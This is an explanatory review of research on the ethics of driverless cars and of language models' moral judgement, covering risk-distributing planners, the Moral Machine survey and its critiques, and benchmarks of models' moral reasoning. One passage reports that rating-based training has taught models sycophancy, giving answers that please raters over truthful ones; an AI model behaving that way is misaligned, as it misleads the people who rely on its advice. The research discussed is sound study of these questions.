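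The duties also leave many choices open. Several gaps between the cyclist and the lorry may satisfy all of them, and RSS has no rule for choosing the one that spreads the risk best. It also has no rule for whom to protect when another driver's mistake has made a collision unavoidable. A car can be blameless in a crash that it could have made less severe. Geisslinger cites early research suggesting that planners based only on responsibility may prioritise avoiding blame over preventing accidents.

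A developer could use RSS to rule out unacceptable paths and a risk calculation to choose among the rest. The maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner already serves a similar purpose to RSS here.

### Language models in rare scenes

Neither approach helps much if the car doesn't understand what is happening, as when a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. Some researchers hope that language models, which have general knowledge about such situations, can reason about what to do before the car acts.

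Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to give such a model values as well in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*. They used a language model to extract 40 keywords from 131 Confucian classics and reduced these by hand to ten principles, including benevolence, moderation and propriety. They then built a library of 135 driving cases, each recording a scene, the principles that apply, the reasoning and the action taken.

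During a drive, the software finds the three cases in which the surrounding vehicles had the most similar positions and movements. The language model reads these cases and a description of the current scene, then chooses whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on.

The team ran 200 half-minute drives in each of three levels of simulated motorway traffic. The system finished without a crash in 93%, 86% and 72% of them, compared with 85%, 63.5% and 47% for the best rival system. The improvement is large, but the system still crashed in 28% of drives at one traffic level, so it is far from ready for the road. The comparison also doesn't show that Confucian values caused the improvement, because every retrieved case also gives the model an example of a driving decision that a person has checked.

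Motorway traffic of this kind is also a weak test of moral judgement, since it contains no children, emergency crews or stopped school buses. The main results exclude the model's response time, which Bi and colleagues measured separately. A car moving at 108 km/h travels 30 metres for every second the model takes to answer.

Waymo released a more relevant test in 2025. Its end-to-end driving dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of rare scenes that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Human raters scored possible paths from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on how closely its path matches the ones they rated highly. Poutine, a vision-language model, won that year's challenge with a score of 7.99. The human drivers in the recordings scored about 8.1 on a separate set of scenes.

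The scores are close, but they don't show that Poutine drives nearly as well as a person. The test compares the model's paths with a recording, so nobody in the scene reacts to them, and an early mistake can't lead to a worse one. Paths also score higher when they agree with the raters, who may be wrong. A model can produce a good path without relying on its written reasoning, as Song and colleagues found with other driving models.

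### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger tried to let the public choose the weights through a survey. In an online experiment, 247 people answered nine questions, each a choice between two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. He calculated each person's weights from their answers. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off person and 11.7% for equality.

The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. But the participants' weights varied widely, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. He suggests instead asking people which settings they could accept. The sample was also narrow, since 80% of participants were men and most were German and aged 20 to 30.

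The weights may not mean the same thing in the planner as in the survey. The survey questions used the harm scores directly, while the planner raises them to the power $\gamma$. The questions also involved probabilities as high as 80%, whereas the average risk to the car in the simulation was about 3 in 100,000. Someone who would give priority to the worst-off person when injury is likely might not do so when it is very unlikely.

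Under European Union rules from 2022, which Geisslinger quotes, a fully automated vehicle must not prioritize protecting the people inside it over those outside. This seems to rule out the self-protective planner but still allows a wide range of weights. In *Enter Technico*, a review of a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, Hölzer (2025) reports their argument that the public has to decide whom cars should save. *According to Whose Morals?* also calls for a public framework of principles, on the grounds that these decisions need legal and social legitimacy.

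Waymo's description of its planner gives no scoring formula, so the public cannot judge how it divides risk between a passenger and a cyclist. Outsiders cannot even tell whether it calculates those risks separately. Watching a few trips would not show this, because planners that weigh the risks differently usually choose nearly the same path. A regulator could learn more from records of the cars passing cyclists thousands of times, showing how much room they gave with and without an oncoming lorry.

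## Surveys of moral preferences, put to people and to language models

Geisslinger asked 247 people how a car should divide risk between strangers. More than two million people have answered much starker questions on the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million of their decisions, from 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models, and some treat a close match with the human answers as a sign of good moral judgement.

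### How the Moral Machine works

Each visitor saw a driverless car that was about to crash, with two possible outcomes. In one example the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicked on the preferable outcome and moved on to the next dilemma. There was no option to reject both outcomes or to answer that it shouldn't matter who the people were.

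The software built the dilemmas from 20 characters, in groups of one to five. It varied nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status, pedestrians or passengers, legal or illegal crossing, and staying on course or swerving. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two testing each of the first six factors and one completely random. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

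Awad and colleagues measured the influence of each factor by its *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{effect of age} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

The average covers everything else that varied between dilemmas. Suppose 200 dilemmas set children against elderly people. Visitors save the children in 90 of the 100 dilemmas where the children are crossing legally, and in 60 of the 100 where they are crossing against the signal. Overall, visitors save the children in 75% of the dilemmas and the elderly people in 25%, so the effect is the difference, 0.50. The real figure for age was 0.49, so visitors saved the younger group about three times out of four.

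This average depends partly on the mix of dilemmas, which the website's designers chose and which need not resemble what happens on real roads. In the example, the effect is 0.8 when the children cross legally and 0.2 when they don't. If only one dilemma in ten had the children crossing illegally, the same visitors with the same opinions would produce an average effect of 0.74. An effect of 0.50 could also mean either that everyone saves the children three times out of four, or that three-quarters of people always save them and the rest never do.

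The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the other six in descending order of strength: saving people crossing legally, people of high status, people of healthy weight, women, and pedestrians, and then staying on course.

### Differences between countries

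Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by how similar their nine effects were and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for saving women and fit people.

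Some of these differences correlate with countries' legal and economic conditions. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to save people who crossed illegally, and those from countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to save people of high status. The second correlation should worry anyone who plans to program a car with local preferences, because the car would copy an inequality that its victims might well object to.

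The country estimates vary in precision, because Awad and colleagues included any country with at least 100 respondents, while the largest sample had 448,125. If 100 people each complete one session, they face only about 200 dilemmas about age, and chance alone could move the measured effect by about 0.12 in either direction. Chance has a negligible effect on the worldwide results, but a large sample doesn't correct for who chose to visit the website, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as definitive. They did find some evidence that the sample's make-up had little effect on the direction of the results. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, no split by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences.

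### When people can choose equal treatment

The German ethics commission ruled out choosing between victims by age or sex, which conflicts with the choices made by the Moral Machine's visitors. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that much of this conflict came from the Moral Machine's method, because a person who has to choose between killing a man and killing a woman cannot answer that the car should ignore sex.

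In one study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain were randomly assigned to one of two questionnaires. The first offered only two unequal options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and 87.7% of respondents chose to save women. The second added the option of treating both groups' lives equally, and 97.9% chose it, so the apparent preference for saving women almost vanished.

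In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine's researchers objected to Bigman and Gray's wording. Both unequal options contained the word "kill", but the equal one did not. The researchers wrote that the equal option could just as accurately have been described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and that fewer people would then have picked it. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study, where the equal option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study, 92.6% still chose to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. But on half of the questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

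Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from visitors who, after the dilemmas, could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment. This was not the most common setting for age, and most people still leaned towards saving the young.

The two teams therefore agree about more than their exchange suggests. When given the chance to say, hardly anyone wants a car to consider whether a pedestrian is male, fit or rich. On status, the Moral Machine's visitors rejected a preference they had shown in their choices a few minutes earlier. The question of age remains unsettled, because about 80% of people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider data suggest that people wanted them treated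 differently. Those sliders started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards repeating them.

Bigman and Gray point out that if the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the averages might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would take that as evidence that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

"Equal treatment" is vague, since a car could treat people equally by tossing a coin, by minimising deaths or by always braking in its lane. There is some evidence that people prefer the last option. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of such surveys, describes one in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not that gave the best outcome. Davnall reached a similar policy from vehicle dynamics.

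### Cars that people praise and cars they would buy

The same person can also give different survey answers depending on who is in the car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The researchers then asked people to imagine riding with a family member and to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to buy such a car. People still thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers, but preferred to buy one that protected them.

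Economists call this a social dilemma. Everyone walks along roads sometimes, so everyone might be safer if all cars minimised casualties. But each buyer is better off if their own car protects its passengers and other people's cars protect pedestrians.

A rule requiring driverless cars to be self-sacrificing could increase deaths if it discouraged people from buying them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, and that replacing them all would cut this to 20 with self-protective driverless cars or 18 with self-sacrificing ones. If half the drivers switch to self-protective cars, 60 people die a year. If the rule means that only 40% switch, about 67 die, even though each self-sacrificing car causes slightly fewer deaths than a self-protective one.

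Robotaxis weaken the dilemma without removing it. Passengers don't choose the car's settings, but they could still avoid a company known for putting pedestrians first. For now, nobody can compare companies on this, because firms such as Waymo don't publish how they weigh passengers against pedestrians.

People's choices depend on whose perspective they take, even when they aren't asked about buying a car. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports that people generally preferred to sacrifice the car's passengers rather than pedestrians. Those who imagined themselves as passengers were more willing to sacrifice pedestrians than those who imagined themselves as pedestrians, and observers came in between. The Moral Machine collects answers from an observer's perspective, which may be the fairest to use in setting a rule but is a poor guide to how people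 will react when they are in the car.

### Whether stated choices predict behaviour

Researchers have used virtual reality to study collision dilemmas because it would be unethical to test people in real ones. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive a simulated car towards groups of computer-generated figures. In one part, set on a mountain road, participants could avoid the figures only by steering into a lane that ended in a chasm. About half consistently drove off the cliff to save a single figure. A line fitted to all the data suggested that people would consistently do so to save five or more.

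At face value, these drivers were more generous than the car buyers. But driving off a virtual cliff is harmless, and a participant may want to look brave or just to see what happens. Unlike a questionnaire, a simulator adds time pressure and a view through the windscreen, but it lacks the danger that makes self-sacrifice difficult. The buying question was hypothetical too, though it did bring the respondent's family and money to mind. Awad and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that researchers could collect only stated preferences because there were no real consumer choices to record. People now pay for driverless rides every day, but they still can't choose between cars with different ethical settings, so researchers still have no such choices to record.

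### Surveys about ordinary driving

Some researchers have moved away from studying fatal crashes, partly because few drivers ever have to choose between victims. Veljko Dubljević and his colleagues use the Agent-Deed-Consequences model, which holds that people judge an act by combining their assessments of the person's character, the act itself and its results. For example, people may judge a driver who runs a red light at an empty junction more harshly if he is showing off than if he is taking someone to hospital, although the deed and the consequences are the same. The model suits everyday traffic, where most bad driving harms nobody. It is harder to apply to a driverless car, which has no motive, so people's judgements of human drivers may not carry over.

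In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) examined in finer detail which considerations matter. They gave 100 people pairs of traffic scenes. Each pair had a critical scene, with a high probability of harm, and an ordinary one. In one critical scene, an empty car with failed brakes approaches two pedestrians, a cashier and a lawyer. Participants rated how relevant each consideration was to the car's decision, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and explained their ratings.

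| Consideration | Critical scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Vulnerability of the person | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Whether the car obeys the law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Participants cared much more about the law and the car itself in ordinary scenes than in crash dilemmas. A planner with weights taken from crash dilemmas would therefore underweight both most of the time. Social status came last in both kinds of scene, consistent with Bigman and Gray's results. Participants also rated the lottery low, which suggests that people who ask for equal treatment don't usually mean a random choice.

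The explanations helped separate reasons that the Moral Machine combines. Someone may want to save a child because the child can't get out of the way, because the death would devastate the family, or because an older person has already had a fair share of life. Only the last reason is about age itself. A car could respond to the first by giving more room to anyone who moves slowly, including an elderly person, without breaking Germany's rule.

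Gros and colleagues present the study as a test of their method, and their sample was small, young and drawn from a university campus. They kept each consideration's highest score across the scenes where it applied, so the ratings show whether a consideration can ever matter, not how much it typically does. About half of the participants thought the list of considerations was incomplete, and the team added environmental harm and energy efficiency based on their suggestions.

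### The same dilemmas put to language models

A language model can answer thousands of Moral Machine dilemmas in an afternoon. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, described the dilemmas in words to 52 models, which had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". Most models answered either 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. The researchers calculated the nine effects for each model and measured how far they lay from the human ones:

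$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the model's effect for factor $k$ and $h_k$ is the human effect. A distance of zero means a perfect match. The January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, and two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 had distances of about 2.0.

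As a baseline, a program that answered by tossing a coin would have nine effects of zero and a distance of about 1.1 or 1.2 from the rounded human figures. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, was therefore no closer to people's answers than the coin-tossing program, and the small Gemma models were much further away. The median commercial model, at 0.9, was only slightly closer than the baseline.

Models can be far from the human average in two very different ways, as the effects for two families of OpenAI models show. Where the human column has a range, bin Ahmad and Takemoto give two rounded values.

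| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | Over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

On most factors the models had the same preferences as people, but much more strongly, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto regard as a worrying rigidity. The difference may be partly an artefact of comparing one respondent with the average of many. If 80% of people always save the larger group and 20% never do, the human effect is 0.6, although every individual is at an extreme. A model that always saves the larger group agrees with 80% of people, but its measured distance from the human result is still 0.4.

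The instability between versions is harder to excuse. When choosing between passengers and pedestrians, one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash would save the pedestrians about 15% of the time and the next about 85%, an effect of 0.7 in opposite directions. Nothing suggests that Google intended this. A carmaker that relied on such a model could find that a routine update had reversed whom its cars protect. Newer versions were also not reliably closer to people's preferences. The distance from those preferences rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1 of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model.

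### Larger models come closer, slowly

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. Distance from the human average fell with size $S$ according to a power law:

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21% ($10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$). Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger, which covers most of the range of sizes that Takemoto tested. In his simplest fit, the distance is about 1.4 for a billion parameters, 1.1 for ten billion, 0.9 for 100 billion and 0.7 for 1,000 billion. So a typical model needs around ten billion parameters before its choices match people's better than coin flips would.

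Size accounts for about half of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.50$). A typical model still lies about a quarter above the trend or a fifth below it, so choosing a different model of the same size can matter as much as choosing one ten times bigger. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the size of their models, so Takemoto used published estimates, which adds error at the top of the size range, where the most capable systems are.

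Models that write out extended reasoning before answering were closer to the human average, mainly among the smaller ones. The fitted figures imply that reasoning reduces the distance from that average by about 30% for models with 1 billion parameters, 9% at 100 billion and not at all at 1,000 billion.

It isn't clear what the larger models have learned. Takemoto argues that they can't have memorised the answers, because software generated the dilemmas from a vast number of combinations. But the Moral Machine's main findings are famous, and a model trained on text about them could apply them to a new dilemma. Larger models generally retain more of their training text, so the trend might partly reflect better recall of those findings.

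### Why matching the average is not the same as being right

Takemoto describes his results as evidence about "moral judgment capabilities", although he also says that the human average is not a universal moral standard. The caveat deserves more weight than the description. Imagine a model that matches people perfectly on species, numbers, legality, swerving and passengers, but follows the German commission by ignoring age, sex, fitness and social status. Using the rounded human effects for those four factors, its distance would be:

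$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.62$$

That score is about the same as GPT-4's best and worse than that of a model that copied every popular prejudice. Teaching the lawful model to save executives rather than homeless people about 65% of the time would improve its score, but most visitors to the Moral Machine rejected that preference when they reached the sliders.

Some models already depart from the average in this direction. Several that bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested favoured people of lower status or unfit people, perhaps because the models had learned to protect the vulnerable. This isn't equal treatment either, and the German rule would forbid it too. But the distance score can't distinguish a model that is fairer than the public from one that is unfair in the opposite way, because it penalises both.

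How well a model matches human preferences also depends on whose preferences are averaged. The Moral Machine's visitors came mostly from Western countries, so a model could match their average closely and still differ widely from the preferences of people in Jakarta or Bogotá. Even a perfect sample of one country would show only what its people prefer, and Keeling argued that such preferences can be immoral.

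Public preferences still deserve a place in the design of cars. Awad and colleagues are probably right to predict a backlash when a driverless car sacrifices a child to save an older person. A regulator who decides that age must not count should know that many people disagree and should be ready to explain the decision. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with written surveys, also argues that such studies can reveal where intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, but are not a blueprint for how cars should behave.

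A model that matched the Moral Machine responses perfectly would have learned nothing about how fast to drive past the vans outside the school, because visitors to the site never had to weigh delay against risk. Gros and colleagues came closer to this question by asking whether arrival time was relevant, but a planner can't use a rating of 2.37 out of 5 to choose between 17 mph and 12 mph.

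## Experiments on how language models reason about moral cases

The Moral Machine studies recorded only which group a model would save, so their results can't show whether the model weighed the lives at stake or repeated material about the survey from its training text. Researchers now often ask models for their reasons too, and check whether the answers change when they should.

### Moral performance and moral competence

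In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, asked how to test whether a language model merely gives morally acceptable answers (moral performance) or gives them because of the considerations that make them right (moral competence). According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they started from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's knowledge of a language and the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion.

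Verdicts on familiar cases can't show which of the two a model has. A model that only links the word "school" with slowing down would give good advice about a hundred ordinary school streets, but not about a street with no school where children are crowding round an ice-cream van.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*, the risk that a model imitates moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. The problem is worse for models than for people, because a model's training text probably includes the standard dilemmas along with decades of commentary on them.

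The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. He said testers should write questions that no model has seen, such as a case of artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother, and repeat each question in different wordings and formats. They should also vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but becomes acceptable when it protects a surprise party, so a competent model would change its answer if the party were added but not if only the day of the week changed.

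Testers need to vary details that should change the model's answer, such as the party, as well as details that should not, such as the weekday. A model that condemned every lie would pass all the weekday tests, and one that answered at random would often pass the party tests.

Moral norms also differ between cultures, a problem that clever question design can't solve, and Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. People within one culture also disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Nozza and colleagues compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people when people agreed with each other, but when people were divided, the models drew on a narrower set of values and missed much of the range of opinion. Many judgement calls divide people, so a high score on cases where people agree is a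 poor guide to how a model will handle them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. This is close to Brian Cantwell Smith's view that judgement requires caring. Experiments on models' answers can't settle whether models meet this higher standard. They can test the weaker kind of competence, which matters for safety because it predicts behaviour in new situations. Haas and colleagues call it "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think today's systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

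### Ratings by ordinary people

The most favorable results for language models come from studies in which people rate how good the answers seem. Zhu and Lazar report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. May says that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Aharoni and colleagues did an earlier study of this type, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). In such tests, people compare human and AI answers without knowing which is which.

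Dillion's result measures how people perceived the model's answers. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, so a model that people rate highly has done what its training rewarded. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that this training has also taught models to produce answers that appeal to the people judging them rather than truthful ones, a tendency known as sycophancy. A columnist also wants to please readers, but she has not been trained to do so on many thousands of rated answers.

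High ratings are still some evidence that a model's arguments are good, since people often like an argument because it is good. They are much better evidence that people will follow the model's advice, so it is worth finding out how good that advice is.

### Five skills on familiar and unfamiliar cases

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) divides moral reasoning into five skills: finding the features of a case that matter, deciding how much each one matters, explaining why, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help.

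For their first experiment, the researchers took 12 short cases from earlier research. Six models answered questions on every case: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 from Meta, and V3 from DeepSeek. Twenty-two members of the public also answered questions on three cases each. Another 590 people then judged the answers. Each judge read pairs of answers on five of the cases and chose the better answer in each pair for each skill.

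To turn these choices into scores, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. It gives each competitor a strength $\beta$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

GPT-4o's answers have a strength of 0.33 for finding relevant features, compared with zero for the public's, so a judge would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 58% of the time.

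Six models were each compared with the public on five skills. In these 30 comparisons, the models did significantly better in 13 and significantly worse in none. GPT-4o did better on four of the five skills. The models most often did better at finding relevant features and noticing missing information. Only GPT-4o was better at explaining why a feature mattered, and only Llama was better at reaching a clear conclusion.

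The second experiment used 12 new cases that could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words from unpublished stories so that the wording did not show which details were relevant. A moral philosopher picked the best 12. The team added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges. This time the models did significantly worse than the public in five of the 30 comparisons and better in one.

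The table shows how often judges would prefer each model's answer to the public's on the first skill, which is finding what matters. These rates are calculated from the published strengths.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
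| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini also did worse at judging how much each feature mattered. No model differed clearly from the public in explaining reasons or reaching conclusions. The models' weakness was in noticing what mattered, a first step that affects all the later ones. For example, a driving system that doesn't detect children on the pavement will not take their safety into account, however well it reasons.

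Kilov and colleagues call the change a striking reversal. The result is cause for concern, but the differences are modest, and the human answers were unusually good. For each case, the researchers collected four to six answers from the public and kept the best. If the chosen answer really was the best of five, and judges always recognised the better answer, one from another member of the public would beat it only one time in six. Claude, the weakest model, won about 41% of the time. So the three models did worse than a well-chosen human answer, but may have been no worse than a typical person.

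The judges also often disagreed with one another. In the second experiment, on average, 73% of the judges who saw a given pair of answers sided with the majority. With eight or nine judges per pair, random choices would produce about 64%. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the agreement was better than chance, though not by much. They also acknowledge that differences in style between human and AI answers may have swayed the judges.

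Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any skill. They may have no advantage in everyday dilemmas, or judges without training may have been unable to recognise their expertise. In the second case, such judges could also fail to recognise expertise in a model.

The two sets of cases differed in several ways. The new ones were unpublished, had their moral vocabulary removed, and went to mostly British judges instead of mostly North American ones. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the decline came from the buried facts and how much from the models' unfamiliarity with the stories. All 24 cases involved personal relationships, which are very different from decisions such as how fast to drive.

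### Newer models and irrelevant detail

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), four of the five researchers and a new colleague returned to the question with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had GPT-5.4 write a thousand cases covering personal, professional and public life. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers had added noise: a short emotional story, irrelevant details within the case or an unrelated chat beforehand.

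Nobody judged whether the lists were right. The test was whether they stayed the same, since irrelevant noise shouldn't change what matters. To compare lists, the researchers used an *embedding model*, which converts a piece of text into a long series of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For two such series, $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

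A score of 1 means the two series point in exactly the same direction. Lists for two unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average, because all such lists sound somewhat alike. Lists for the same case with and without noise averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. A 2024 model with only half a billion parameters fell to about 0.61 or lower under several kinds of noise, which shows that the measure can detect a complete failure.

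Smaller failures could easily go undetected by this test, because the researchers match each feature with the most similar one on the other list and average the results. In an invented example, a model lists ten features of a street scene, but noise causes it to leave out one, the child behind the van. If the other nine match at 0.86 and the child's best match is 0.60, the average falls only from 0.86 to 0.83. The model would still pass comfortably despite missing the most important fact.

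The cases may also have been easier to read than the 12 new ones in *Discerning What Matters*, from which the researchers had removed morally loaded language. In the later study, they rejected cases with too little such language and favoured the clearest examples of each moral theme. The added details diluted that language but left the original cues in place.

The later study isn't a strict replication, because it has no human answers for comparison. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could pass by producing the same generic list every time. Still, their result makes it unlikely that ordinary irrelevant detail completely confuses current models. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both studies, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that on this test, noticing what matters in a written case "basically seems solved". He adds that the test may be too weak to tell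 good models apart.

### Scoring reasons against an expert's list

Philosophers can also write down in advance what a good answer should contain. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for *MoReBench*, a test with 1,000 dilemmas in which an AI system either advises a person or has to act by itself. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote a *rubric* of at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. A second expert reviewed each rubric.

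Each criterion has a weight from +3, for a point that a good answer must include, to −3, for something it must avoid. A model earns the weight of each point it includes and each fault it avoids, and its score is the share of the total it has earned:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j c_j\,\lvert p_j \rvert}{\sum_j \lvert p_j \rvert}$$

Here $p_j$ is the weight of a criterion, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. In an invented rubric with weights of 3, 2, 2 and −3, an answer that makes the first two points, misses the third and avoids the fault weighted −3 scores 8 out of 10, or 80%.

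Another language model marks the answers, because philosophers could not check tens of thousands of criteria for every new system. Chiu and colleagues compared its marking with that of human experts on 7,176 decisions. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrongly credited and wrongly refused criteria, was 76% for the group of answers it marked least well. It therefore makes a fair number of mistakes on individual criteria, though many of these should cancel out over a whole test.

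The team mainly graded the reasoning that models write before they answer. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logically weighing considerations against each other. Avoiding harmful advice is easier, since even an empty response would do it. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' reliance on the tutor with the risk that they would play worse in tournaments.

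Larger models didn't reliably do better on MoReBench, although they matched people's judgements more closely on the Moral Machine. The smallest model scored highest in several model families, apparently because it wrote out steps that a larger one left unsaid. Maths and coding scores didn't predict MoReBench scores either.

Two groups of experts wrote good analyses of the same 30 dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions, and their analyses got similar scores on the rubrics. The rubrics therefore seem to reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it supports, which is appropriate for dilemmas that reasonable people could decide either way.

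Those analyses don't quite show whether the models' scores are good or bad by human standards, because the paper's description of the scoring and its formula imply different scales. The analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The description suggests a scale from 0 to 1, which would mean that experts satisfied about 54% of a rubric. The formula runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale the same figures would mean about 77%. Leading models' final answers now score around 70%, so they could be well ahead of the experts or somewhat behind them.

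### Asking models to write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar argue that the test made models look worse than they are. The experts had written rubrics listing everything a good answer might cover, while the models had written essays, and an essay that follows one line of argument will leave out many reasonable points. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how much of each human rubric the model's rubric contained.

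| Model | Share of human rubric in the model's rubric | Score for open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points. This is good evidence that they can list the relevant considerations when asked, and that their open answers include fewer than they could list.

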